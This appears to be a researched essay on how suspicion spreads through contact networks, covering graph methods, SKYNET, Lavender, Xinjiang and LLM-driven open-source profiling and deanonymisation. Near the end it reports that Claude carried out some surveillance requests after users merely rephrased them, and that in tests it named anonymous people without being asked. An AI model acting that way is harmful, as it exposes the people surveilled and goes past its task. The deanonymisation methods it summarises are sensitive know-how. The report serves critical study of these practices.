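Suppose the police know that Adam and Farah steal cars. Carl has been in touch with both of them. Adam's sister Beth has been in touch with Adam and her colleague Evan, who has been in touch only with Beth. With d = 0.5, Carl's score after the first update is 0.5 × (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.5, and Beth's is 0.5 × (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.25. Evan's score stays at 0 because Beth's was 0 when the round began.

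| Person | Contacts | Start | After one round | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam (known suspect) | Beth, Carl | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Farah (known suspect) | Carl | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Carl | Adam, Farah | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Beth | Adam, Evan | 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Evan | Beth | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

A two-hop rule starting from Adam would list Carl, Beth and Evan without distinguishing them. The scores put Carl first.

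The scores also limit the influence of hubs. If Dina's garage has 400 contacts and Adam is the only suspect among them, her score is about 0.001, and she adds almost nothing to her customers' scores. But averaging also makes people with few contacts look suspicious, and many of them are simply old or lonely. If Adam's mother uses her phone only to call Adam, her score is 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1 = 0.5, the same as Carl's.

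A random walk gives the same scores. The walk starts at Beth, and before each step it stops with probability one half; otherwise it moves to a random contact of the current person. Beth's score is the probability that the walk reaches a known suspect before stopping. *Node Classification in Social Networks* (2011), a survey of these methods, similarly defines a person's label as the probability that a random walk from that person ends at someone with the label.

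In belief propagation, the analyst specifies how the label at one end of a link affects the label at the other, for example that 30 percent of a gang member's contacts are members, compared with 1 percent of other people's. The algorithm passes the resulting probabilities along the links until they settle. The method can also handle links between people who tend to have different labels. A romance fraudster writes mostly to victims, so a link to one should make a person look more like a victim than an accomplice. *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation* (Gatterbauer, Günnemann and colleagues, 2014) simplified the method so that it is guaranteed to settle. In the paper's fastest version, each label depends only on the nearest labelled people, which is close to counting hops.

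All these methods require someone to assume how strongly suspicion passes along a link. If the assumed strength is too high, every score is too high, and the algorithm cannot detect the error.

### Letting the model choose

A graph neural network learns from examples how much a link should matter. Each person starts with a list of numbers, such as calls per day, hours of use and cities visited. GraphSAGE, a widely used design, updates each list like this:

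new list = f(W × [own list, average of the contacts' lists])

W is a table of weights, and f is a simple function that lets the network represent more than straight-line relationships. During training, the computer adjusts the weights until the final lists separate the known criminals from everyone else as well as possible. Each round of updating adds information from one hop further away, so three rounds reach three hops. Unlike label propagation, the network can learn that some kinds of contact matter and others don't. It might learn to ignore a sister's weekly call if the training data contained enough similar calls.

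Most recent tests on criminal networks use financial data rather than phone records, because researchers can get that data. In the Elliptic dataset, each node is a Bitcoin transaction and each link is a flow of money. Of its 203,769 transactions, 46,564 are labeled "licit" or "illicit". Earlier studies found that graph networks beat other models, but those studies trained the networks with links from the test period, which an investigator would not yet have.

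Maganti (2026), in *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability*, withheld those links, training on the first 34 periods, each about two weeks long, and testing on the last 15. GraphSAGE, the best graph network, had an F1 score of 0.689 (F1 combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1). A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, scored 0.821. The graph networks scored lower even though Maganti used their test-period performance to decide when to stop training them, which should have helped them.

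The random forest did use some information about links, since 71 of its 165 features for each transaction summarised the neighbouring transactions. The result therefore suggests that simple averages over neighbours already captured most of the useful information in the links. In another experiment, GraphSAGE did better with randomly shuffled links (0.380) than with the real ones (0.290). Both scores are poor, so this is weaker evidence, but Maganti offers a plausible explanation, which is that illicit transactions mostly have licit neighbours, so averaging over the neighbours makes them look innocent.

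Tests on simulated data can be even more misleading, because a model may learn how the researchers made the data. In *Payroll Fraud Detection in Synthetic HR/ERP Graphs* (2026), graph networks got nearly perfect scores at finding fraud in simulated companies. But much simpler models that saw only the types of connection around each pair of records also separated fraud almost perfectly from deliberately similar honest cases. The program that generated the data had planted fraud in recognisable shapes. After the researchers changed the program, the simple models did no better than chance on matched pairs.

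Graph networks can help when each person's own behaviour reveals little. In *TRAVELFRAUDBENCH* (2026), a simulation of fraud rings in travel booking, graph networks outperformed a model that looked at each user separately. The designers deliberately made each fraudster's own behaviour hard to tell from an honest customer's.

### Predicting links that nobody recorded

Models can also propose links that are missing from the records. *Deep Learning Criminal Networks* (2023) removed known partnerships at random from networks of corruption scandals in Spain and Brazil and from a criminal intelligence network, and a GraphSAGE model recovered them accurately. But real gaps are not random, because high-risk people avoid channels that others can observe and surveillance concentrates on certain targets (*Missing Links in Public Email and Covert Networks*, 2026).

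Bingham (2026), in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, tested the harder case with leaked records of offshore companies, such as the Panama Papers. The records name the true owners of some companies, and Bingham hid 84,172 of these ownership links. The method then had to pick the real owner of a company over a decoy with a similar number of other links. About a fifth of the owners had no other links, and for them the method was right exactly half the time. Bingham proved that no method that uses only the shape of the network can do better for these owners. Accuracy reached 95.5 percent for owners with more than 40 other links, but there were only 176 such cases. In 94 percent of cases the owner had three or fewer other links, and accuracy was at most 67 percent. The method therefore finds careless or sociable people more easily than careful criminals.

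When a model proposes links, small choices can also greatly change the number of suspects. *Statistical Crime Linkage* (2025) trained a model on solved romance frauds and used it to guess which of 300 unsolved cases had the same perpetrator. The model predicted that 17,729 of the 44,850 possible pairs were linked. A second program then grouped the cases by suspect, and found three, 84 or 143 suspects depending on one setting. The researchers chose 84 because it best matched the number of victims per suspect in the solved cases.

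The results of the two steps are hard to reconcile. The three most prolific of the 84 suspects had 54, 40 and 23 victims, and 54 others had only one each. Whatever the numbers for the other 27, at most about 3,400 pairs of victims could have shared a suspect. If the grouping is right, more than 80 percent of the predicted links join victims of different suspects.

### SKYNET

The NSA tried to find al-Qaeda's couriers in Pakistan by training a model on a handful of known ones. The Intercept (2015) published presentations about the work that Snowden had leaked. In the main one, *SKYNET*, from June 2012, analysts asked whether they could scan about 55 million phones seen in Pakistan to find those that "behave similarly" to the couriers' phones. They wrote that they did this without call chaining from known numbers. A person could therefore come under suspicion because their phone behaved like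 a courier's, even if they had never contacted a suspect.

The analysts computed 80 features for each phone from its metadata, such as how the phone travelled, whether it mostly received calls, and how often its user swapped SIM cards or handsets. They knew that seven phones belonged to couriers. They held back one at a time, trained a model on the other six and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and checked how high the one they had held back scored. They assumed that the random phones belonged to innocent people, which was reasonable because couriers are so rare.

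The NSA reported how often each method wrongly flagged random phones when it was set to miss half of the couriers. A simple comparison with the average courier flagged 20 percent of the random phones, and a random forest flagged 0.18 percent. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, and the rate fell to 0.008 percent.

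These rates look tiny, but the model was meant to scan a country:

| False positive rate | Innocent phones flagged among 55 million | Precision if 1,000 phones are couriers' | Precision if 100 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 percent | 99,000 | 0.5 percent | 0.05 percent |
| 0.008 percent | 4,400 | 10 percent | 1 percent |

The numbers of couriers are assumptions, and the rates are uncertain. With seven couriers in the data, the threshold that finds half of them depends on roughly one phone, the fourth-highest scorer among them. A rate of 0.008 percent means eight phones in the sample of 100,000. The slides also don't make clear whether the analysts tested the model on the same random phones they had used to train it. If they did, the rates would be too low.

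Another problem with the extra training examples was that the analysts had chosen them partly for their travel patterns, so the model was bound to learn that such travel was suspicious. The analysts also checked the rankings by counting how many of the top 500 phones the NSA was already monitoring. They found 21, against 0.64 expected by chance, and took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The result does show that the model was better than chance at finding the kind of phone the NSA already chose to watch, but the other 479 remained unexplained.

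On one slide, the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore "probably" belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide gives a terrorist watch-list number for Zaidan, labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received recordings from him to broadcast. A reporter who travels to meet al-Qaeda leaders and returns with their messages looks like a courier in phone records.

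In one sense the model had worked, since someone in touch with al-Qaeda's leaders could lead the NSA to them. Bin Laden had worried in 2010 that governments might be monitoring Zaidan without the journalist's knowledge. But the label was wrong. As The Intercept noted, the watch-list number suggests that the NSA or another agency had filed Zaidan as a suspect before SKYNET scored his phone. The high score may therefore have seemed to confirm an earlier judgment, which the presentation does not explain.

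Contact-chaining returned at a later stage. In a second presentation, also published by The Intercept, analysts combined the travel patterns with whether a person was "one or two hops" from other suspects. They also looked for people who travelled with a suspect or whose phones were in the same place at the same time as a suspect's, then repeated the procedure with the new numbers. A person was to review the results.

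### What SKYNET led to

No public document shows that a SKYNET score led to anyone's death. Some press reports implied that the model chose targets for drone strikes, and Michael Hayden, the former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". But the June 2012 slides call the results preliminary, and the NSA declined to answer questions about how it used the results.

Zaidan sued, arguing that the score had put him on a US kill list. In 2018 the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in *Zaidan v. Trump*. The judge accepted for the purposes of the ruling that SKYNET had listed him, but called the inference that he was therefore on a kill list "mere speculation", noting that he had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the US had attacked. The ruling did not determine how the agency used the scores.

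Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it more likely that such scores were one source among several. It warns that even then, they could change who counts as a target. In wartime, civilians lose their protection from attack if they take a direct part in the fighting, a test of conduct that reflects the principle that guilt is personal. A model that scores people by their movements and contacts could replace that test with one based on whom they resemble or know, and a mistaken attack cannot be undone.

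### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew sister site Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. The report relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, according to The Conversation. They said that Lavender had identified as many as 37,000 people as potential targets, and that the military had bombed many of them in their homes.

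By this account, Lavender learned from data about known militants and rated other people by how many of the same features they had. +972 took its examples of features from a 2021 book that it attributed to the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. The examples included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, though many people change phones and addresses in a war. The officers also said the system sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

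Internal checks found that at least 10 percent of the people Lavender flagged had no apparent association with Hamas, according to IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, so its precision was 90 percent at best. Ten percent of the 37,000 people flagged is 3,700, or about 0.17 percent of Gaza's roughly 2.2 million people. That is almost the same as SKYNET's false positive rate of 0.18 percent. Lavender's list was far more precise than SKYNET's because militants are much more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers are in Pakistan, so the 90 percent figure is weak evidence of how good the model was.

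The meaning of the 10 percent figure also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. If they accepted anyone with any apparent association with Hamas, the list could include people who only knew members, and well over 10 percent of the people on it could be non-fighters.

The officers said they had approval to act on the list without examining why the system had chosen someone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that their main check was whether the target was a man, and that some spent about 20 seconds on each target. Such a check would remove a militant's sister from the list but not his brother or his male accountant.

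The Israeli military disputed this account. As Nover noted in *Israel's lethal AI*, it did not deny that Lavender existed, but it said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described its systems as tools that help analysts bring intelligence together, and said that people made the targeting decisions. Nobody outside the military has examined the system or the sample behind the 10 percent figure, so the public evidence consists of six anonymous officers' accounts and the military's denials. Both sides agree that a computer system contributed to choosing targets, but they disagree about whether anyone seriously checked the results.

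### Xinjiang

A system can spread suspicion across a whole population without machine learning. In China's Xinjiang region, police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which gathers data on residents and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch (2019), an advocacy group, obtained the mobile app that officials use to communicate with the platform and reverse-engineered it to find out what data it collected. The code suggested that the platform used simple "if this, then that" rules. At the time, the government was subjecting the region's 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression, and Human Rights Watch cited credible estimates that up to a million people were in "political education" camps.

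People's associations counted directly against them. Human Rights Watch (2020) obtained a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had apparently flagged, and whom officials had then evaluated and sent to the camps. The South China Morning Post's *China's big data policing platform 'arbitrarily' targets Uygurs in Xinjiang* reports that the grounds included family relations, personal relationships and travel, all of them legal.

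Flagging relatives quickly increases the number of people flagged. Suppose the police flag 1 percent of 13 million people, or 130,000, for something they did, and each has ten relatives who would not otherwise be flagged. The rule then adds 1.3 million people, and more than nine in ten flags are due only to a relative. The rule includes these people by design, not through statistical error, so an accurate system would be no less unjust.

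Simple rules were easier for outsiders to interpret. Once Human Rights Watch had the code, it could tell which behaviour brought people to police attention. With a random forest or a neural network, it could have run the model but would have found it much harder to explain why any one person was on the list.

### Where a learned score does better

The clearest gain from machine learning is a better-ranked list. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) tested models for detecting money laundering on 303,129 payments, of which 44 were confirmed cases. A model that used payment data without the network had an average precision of 0.005 across all possible cut-offs. A graph network that kept a memory of each account's past raised it to 0.17. But both models caught 40 of the 44 cases at 200 alerts a day, the assumed capacity of the bank's analysts. A better ranking helps investigators most when they can check only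 a few names, but errors in the ranking also hurt them most then.

Learned models can make finer distinctions among hubs than a rule that excludes them all, but they don't do so automatically. *SALT-GNN* (Losavio, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) found that graph networks were consistently worse at classifying accounts with many incoming transfers. One reason is that many networks divide a fixed amount of attention among an account's contacts, so a suspicious transfer among a thousand ordinary ones gets very little. Telling the network how many transfers there were, and how widely they varied, raised F1 by 16 to 20 points for the busiest accounts on one dataset and by 3 to 6 points for busy accounts on two others.

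### Where it does worse

A learned score depends on its examples, and investigators have few. The NSA had only seven couriers as examples. Even with thousands of examples, the patterns can go out of date, as *Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (2026) found with Bitcoin. In one two-week period, 46 percent of the alerts in the top 1 percent were correct, but two periods later only 1 percent were. The share of active accounts that were illicit had only halved, from 0.8 to 0.4 percent, so the base rate explains little of the fall. Maganti saw a similar collapse at the same point and linked it to the closure of darknet markets, which changed criminals' behavior from what the model had learned.

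A score is also harder to question than a link. If an officer says that Carl is on the list because he phoned both Adam and Farah, Carl can explain the calls. But when a model puts him there using 80 features and hundreds of decision trees, he has nothing specific to answer, and the officer may not know the reason either. A high score alone is hard to reconcile with reasonable articulable suspicion, which requires specific facts that somebody can state.

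Finally, a model learns to reproduce the judgments of whoever supplied the labels. If New York trained one on its gang database, the model would learn which young men officers tend to list, including those listed for standing outside their own homes. Testing it on other entries from the same database would not expose the problem, because copying the officers' mistakes would raise its score.

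## What do language models add to open-source investigation?

Phone companies keep call records in tables, which a computer can search to trace a chain of contacts. But much of what people reveal about each other is in ordinary language or pictures, such as posts, photographs, court files and chat messages. Until recently an investigator had to go through these to learn that one person was another's cousin, driver or boss. Large language models can now do much of that reading. They matter most in open-source investigation, which works from material that anyone can see or buy, such as social media posts. Mainly, they reduce the work in each step so that one investigator can look into thousands of people. But the dossiers they produce contain mistakes that a careful analyst would avoid.

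### Collecting posts and finding relationships

Suppose the police investigating Adam know only his name and where he works. They have to collect what is online about him, find the people and relationships in it, work out who is behind each account, draw the network, and write up anyone who looks important.

Analysts used to collect material with search engines and small programs that checked for a username or pulled data from a particular site. Many of these programs returned false matches or stopped working when a site changed, and the analyst still had to piece the results together. An LLM agent, a model that uses tools and plans each step from the results of the last, can do most of this alone. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes IcebergExplorer, an agent built to measure how exposed people are. It starts from a name and an employer or university, writes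 search queries, and scores the short extract under each result for relevance, novelty and likely value. It opens only the promising pages, checks that they concern the right person, and adds, corrects or deletes entries in a file. It then writes new queries to fill gaps in the file. For example, an entry saying that someone studied computer science might prompt a search for them on GitHub, where programmers share code.

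The next step is to find relationships. Suppose Adam posts: "Cheers to Faz for sorting the van again, tell your brother he still owes me." A phone record would show at most that two numbers had been in touch. A model can extract that Adam knows someone called Faz, that Faz has supplied a van more than once, and that Faz has a brother who owes Adam money. Older software could pick out names but handled slang and implied facts badly. *Social-HUMINT* (Casoria and Romano, 2026) tested an LLM pipeline on the public social media data of 14 volunteers. The pipeline extracted stated facts with an F1 score of 97.3 percent, and its guesses about unstated facts averaged 4.73 out of 5 for accuracy. The sample was small, but rule-based software did far worse on the same data.

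Reading the text can also clear people. If Beth wishes her "little brother" Adam a happy birthday, the model can find an innocent explanation for her calls that the phone records could not supply.

A harder problem is that documents refer to the same person in many ways. A court file might call a woman "Rosa M.", "Defendant R." and "the driver". If the software treats these as three people, a central figure appears as three minor ones. *LINK-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025) addresses this in legal case files on human smuggling by using an LLM to keep a running record of whom each expression refers to. It produced 45 percent fewer duplicate nodes and 32 percent fewer irrelevant ones than earlier methods. These figures measure how tidy the network is, not whether it is accurate, which is harder to check. *CORE-KG* (2025), a similar system for smuggling cases, had no correct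 networks to compare its results with. Software that merges references too readily makes the opposite error, such as combining two men called Faz into one man with both men's connections.

Some models can also guess relationships from pictures. In *VeilLens* (2026), a paper about a tool for hiding such clues, four leading models classified the relationship between two people in a photograph into one of six types, without knowing who the people were, and were right 67.5 to 73.1 percent of the time. Given the photograph of 15-year-old Sam with Omar at the basketball court, such a model would probably answer that they were friends and would probably be right, but that answer wouldn't show whether Sam is in a gang.

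### Matching accounts to people

If Faz's account does not give a real name, the police have to decide whether it belongs to Farah. Matching two records to one person, called entity resolution, used to take a skilled investigator hours per account. Most pseudonymous users were safe because nobody would spend that long on them.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how far models have changed this. In their method, an LLM first condenses each account's posts into a profile of details such as jobs, places and hobbies. A second program turns each profile into a list of numbers, with similar profiles getting similar numbers, and uses them to find the candidates closest to the target. An LLM then compares these candidates with the target and picks the most likely match, or none. Finally, the system ranks its matches by confidence so that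 the user can keep only the surest ones.

The researchers used accounts whose owners they could already identify, so they knew the right answers. For one test, they took users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the names and links. For two others, they split each Reddit user's posts in half and tried to match the halves.

| Test | People to match | Candidates | Recall at 90 percent precision | Recall at 99 percent precision |
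|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn page to Hacker News account | 987 | about 89,000 | 55 percent | 33 to 45 percent |
| Reddit posts in different film communities | 9,781 | 9,781 | 8.5 percent | 2.8 percent |
| Reddit posts before and after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | 67 percent | 38 percent |

At 90 percent precision, an older method adapted from a 2008 study that identified people from their Netflix ratings had a recall of 0.1 percent on the first test and 0.4 percent on the third. The paper gives two figures for the strictest setting, 99 percent precision, on the first test because two analyses gave different results. The difference is unsurprising, since some 450 matches at that precision allow for only four or five mistakes.

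The film test was hard because the model saw only people's opinions about films, and about half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. People who post more are much easier to identify. Recall at 90 percent precision was 3.1 percent for users with one film in common and 48.1 percent for those with ten or more.

Matching gets harder only gradually as the pool of candidates grows. The paper's best result, 68 percent recall at 90 percent precision, came from matching LinkedIn pages against 1,000 Hacker News accounts. With 89 times as many candidates, recall fell to 55 percent. The researchers extrapolate that recall would be about 45 percent with a million candidates.

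They also acknowledge that people who publish a link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so the method would probably find fewer people who are. In the main tests, every person had a match among the candidates, whereas an investigator usually does not know whether the owner of Faz's account is in the pool. The researchers estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a version of their method could find 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision.

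That estimate is much less certain than it looks. The test included 5,000 accounts that had no match, and precision could reach 90 percent only if the method wrongly named none of them at its strictest setting. Zero errors in 5,000 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06 percent. At that rate, 10,000 accounts would produce, on average, six wrong names and 0.09 right ones, a precision of about 1.5 percent.

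In a separate experiment, the researchers gave an agent a description of each of 338 Hacker News users and let it search the web. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and cost $1 to $4 per person. They also tried it on 33 scientists whose interviews the AI company Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. It offered names for 11, nine of which appeared to be correct.

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used an agent on search histories that AOL released in 2006 without names. They picked 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or interests, and the agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm from public evidence. An agent may also identify people without being asked to. In artificial test cases where the task was an ordinary analysis of two sets of records, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous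 person to a name in 16 of 20 cases. An analyst who asks for a summary of some anonymous posts could therefore also receive a name.

The same paper shows that models don't always beat older methods. In a test that gave agents only two slightly inaccurate film ratings per person and 1,000 candidates, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right person 79 percent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 percent for a purpose-built program and 53 percent for Claude 4.5.

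### Drawing the network

Compiling the list of people and relationships used to be the difficult part of mapping a network. Once the list exists, ordinary software can draw the network and calculate who is central to it. Shapiro (2026) presented a network of 3,200 nodes and 5,000 links that maps the organisations behind China's hacking operations in *Studying the PRC Offensive Cybersecurity Ecosystem with AI-Enabled Open-Source Social Network Graphs*, a talk at the security conference LABScon. Shapiro said that AI can now build such a graph in days. Defenders want these graphs because an attack is easier to trace if they know which companies work for which agencies.

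Shapiro's main warning is that the most important information is also the most likely to be missing. A common measure, betweenness centrality, counts how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others, so it is good at finding go-betweens like Carl. But it grossly underrates a country's top intelligence agency, which keeps its relationships secret and so has few links in a network drawn from public and leaked documents.

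Leaks can also distort a network by inflating an organisation's links. The Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon has far more links in Shapiro's network than it otherwise would, because so much of the data about it comes from a leak. Software that looks for organisations in similar positions tends to pair it with Qianxin, a much larger cybersecurity company, rather than with a firm of its own size.

Nodes in this network average about three links (each of the 5,000 links has two ends, shared among 3,200 nodes), so one missing or invented link can change a node's position considerably. A network drawn from Adam's posts would have the same problem. Friends who post constantly would appear in the middle, and Farah, if she is careful, would appear at the edge or not at all. Shapiro argues that analysts therefore need to know how a graph was built before they trust an algorithm that runs on it, and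 that AI can reduce or worsen these problems.

### Writing the dossier

Chen and colleagues compared their agent's dossiers with dossiers compiled by human experts. The subjects were 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and the researchers checked every fact by hand.

| Who compiled the dossier | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100 percent | 18 minutes |
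| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92 percent | 5 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93 percent | 21 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79 percent | 14 minutes |

The Gemini version cost less than $3 per person. Academics leave unusually full public records, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 volunteers from various occupations, who checked their own dossiers. The agent found an average of 68 facts per person, and 92 percent were correct.

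The agent's dossiers are fuller than the experts' and contain more mistakes. At 93 percent accuracy, a dossier of 96 facts has about seven false ones, and the GPT-4.1 version has about 21. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones may well do better. But a false statement in a dossier looks just like a true one, and how such errors build up along a chain is a separate question.

The most revealing entries are inferences that no single source contains. The agent inferred where one volunteer's family home was because the volunteer posted from cafés near work during the week and from another city at weekends. It also estimated the volunteer's wealth from the restaurants they posted about. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed that this was right. If police compiled a similar dossier on Beth because of her calls to Adam, they would learn far more about her than the calls revealed.

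An agent that reads the open web can also pick up planted material. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of such systems, describes a small test in which ten people judged AI-written threat reports to be genuine about as often as real ones. The review also questions how well humans can catch an agent's errors, citing a study of experienced threat analysts whose median familiarity with LLMs was two out of five.

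### Smugglers, war crimes and leaked files

The same steps can help investigators who start from a crime rather than a suspicious acquaintance. The smuggling systems read legal case files, which already record the accusations, to understand how the networks operate. *Combining Knowledge Graphs and NLP to Analyze Instant Messaging Data* (2025) describes a system that analysed messages for an actual criminal investigation under an official contract. To protect private information, it did not send the messages to outside AI services. The paper also cites earlier work on fighting human trafficking, including a search engine for investigators. Trafficking differs from smuggling because it involves exploiting the victims, and investigators are often trying to find who controls them.

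In a war-crimes inquiry, the link between two people can be part of the offence. International law can hold commanders responsible for crimes by troops under their control if they knew or should have known about them and did not act. Investigators therefore have to work out who commanded whom, perhaps from thousands of soldiers' posts and photographs in a language they don't read. An LLM could translate the posts, extract ranks and unit names, and suggest which accounts belong to the same unit. Guilt would still be personal, because the prosecution would also have to prove what the commander knew or should have known.

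Journalists face a similar reading task when they receive a leak. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories found a brochure from a company called S2T Unlocking Cyberspace in files leaked from the Colombian military. It advertised a surveillance product meant to profile social media users and infiltrate private chat groups. A model that can search a leak for every mention of a company and its clients would save reporters weeks. Reporters also have a strong incentive to check what it finds, because publishing a false link can lead to a libel suit. The case for using LLMs in journalism and war-crimes work is based on how well they fit the task, and lacks measured results like those for deanonymisation.

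People can also investigate themselves. Chen and colleagues used their agent's reports to help volunteers ask websites to delete material about them, and some of the sources were taken down.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) supports Forbidden Stories' reporting on S2T. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it linked to the company. According to the report, the user had been giving Claude batches of about 25 social media posts and asking for each author's location, demographic group and political leanings.

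### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

Most of the surveillance cases in Anthropic's report involve governments or their contractors. The company can see what people ask its models to do but often can't see what happens afterwards. It chose the cases because they were notable, so they are better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

In Mali, a single consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers the country's three mobile operators and about 25 million SIM cards, and collects call records, text messages and phone calls. It can recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, infer secret meetings, and match people against the national biometric registry. An LLM in the platform writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The warrant requirement was removed from this feature at the operator's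 request, although Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. A user of Lakana 360 can start with any number in the country, whereas an NSA analyst needed a suspicious seed to begin a chain.

In this case, the consultant used Claude to engineer the platform, not to write the dossiers. The platform runs on models installed on its own computers, so Anthropic stopped the design work but not the surveillance when it banned the consultant's account.

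In Iran, two linked units associated with paramilitary and domestic security agencies used Claude. One used it to run a network analysis of 155,216 tweets, which produced a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor. Such analysis is usually based on who replies to, mentions or reposts whom, so an account can stand out partly because of the accounts it interacts with. The organisation claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. The other unit used Claude to build tools for identifying people, including a browser extension, disguised as a prayer-times app, that collected the identities of social network users.

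In the clearest example of lower labour costs, a Chinese intelligence operation dealing with religious affairs shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its subjects ranged from senior leaders to private citizens and included Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. Each dossier had to list any leverage that officials could use against the person.

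Personal relationships can be used as leverage. Another China-based operation used Claude to analyse messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups in order to recruit informants among or near Uyghur fighters in Syria. It singled out people who still had family in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could reach relatives who were not suspects themselves.

Claude refused some surveillance requests but carried out others, sometimes after the user had simply rephrased them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some operators had moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards got in their way (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). He also said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. The cases are consistent with this, since the targets belong to groups that these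 governments have long watched. But cheaper surveillance lets a government watch more people within each group, including those who would not previously have been worth an analyst's time.

### What US agencies use

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes an inventory of its AI systems. The January 2026 edition lists more than 200 active uses, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, had added 25 uses since the previous summer.

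DHS's inventory entry for *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* describes an LLM that adds a summary to each tip the public submits online, so that staff can grasp it before reading the details and act sooner on urgent ones. This could save a lot of routine work. It also means that the first thing an officer learns about a person may be a model's summary of a stranger's accusation.

Customs and Border Protection, another DHS agency, uses AI to search social media and other open sources for possible threats and grounds for refusing people admission to the country. DHS's entry for the tool, *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, states that an officer reviews and verifies the results and that they are never the sole basis for a decision.

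The most disputed tool is ELITE, which the data-analysis company Palantir built for ICE. The inventory describes it as using generative AI to help officers extract information from records such as warrants and criminal histories. Internal material obtained by 404 Media and reported in *‘ELITE’* shows that the tool also maps potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each, and gives a confidence score for the person's current address, drawing partly on data from the federal health department. ICE has used it to find places where many people it might detain could be living.

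DHS says ELITE is not a "high-impact" system, which would require stricter risk controls, because it produces only standardised addresses and is not the main basis for any decision. That may be true of a decision to arrest a particular person. But if officers use the map to choose where to go, people who live near many targets are more likely to meet them, whatever their own status. New York's gang database had a similar effect when police marked whole housing complexes as gang locations.

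The government's use of AI on visa holders is harder to establish. In March 2025 the Washington Examiner, citing Axios, reported that the State Department's "Catch and Revoke" program scanned social media for foreigners who appeared to support Hamas. The department would not comment on its use of AI. JNS's *US State Department to vet social media of student visa applicants* reports that officials later confirmed the program but remained vague about what the AI did, and that the government had revoked at least 300 visas by late May. The Washington Examiner's *Judge rules State Department can’t deny visas using Trump travel ban* (2025) reports that later that year the department said it was reviewing more than 55 million visa holders for possible violations.

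It is unclear from these numbers how many of the revocations began with an automated flag. Such a system would have to be very accurate to avoid flagging many people by mistake. An error rate of one visa holder in a thousand would wrongly flag 55,000 people.

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the government allege that officials use AI to watch noncitizens' posts for views the government dislikes, especially at universities (amended complaint published by the digital rights group EFF, 2026). No court has yet decided whether this is true. Officials also check the online presence of most applicants for temporary visas. According to the immigration law firm Fragomen (2026), a July 2026 court order in a different case left those checks in force, and they now cover more types of visa. The checks do not necessarily involve an LLM. A history by the Brennan Center (2019) shows that DHS was already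 testing automated searches of visa applicants' social media before 2017.

Procurement documents show what agencies want or have bought, which is weaker evidence of what they do:

| Document | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| ICE notice about licences for Zignal Labs, whose software the company says analyses 8 billion posts a day | ICE was buying access |
| Request for information about hiring 30 contractors to build profiles from social media for ICE | ICE was interested in hiring them |
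| Congressional letter about Palantir systems that link people to phones and addresses, and PenLink tools that monitor social media | Members of Congress had read reports of their use |

The first comes from Truthout's *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program*, the second from a letter Senator Kaine's office published, and the third from Representative Goldman's office (2026).

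### Cost, numbers and kinds of link

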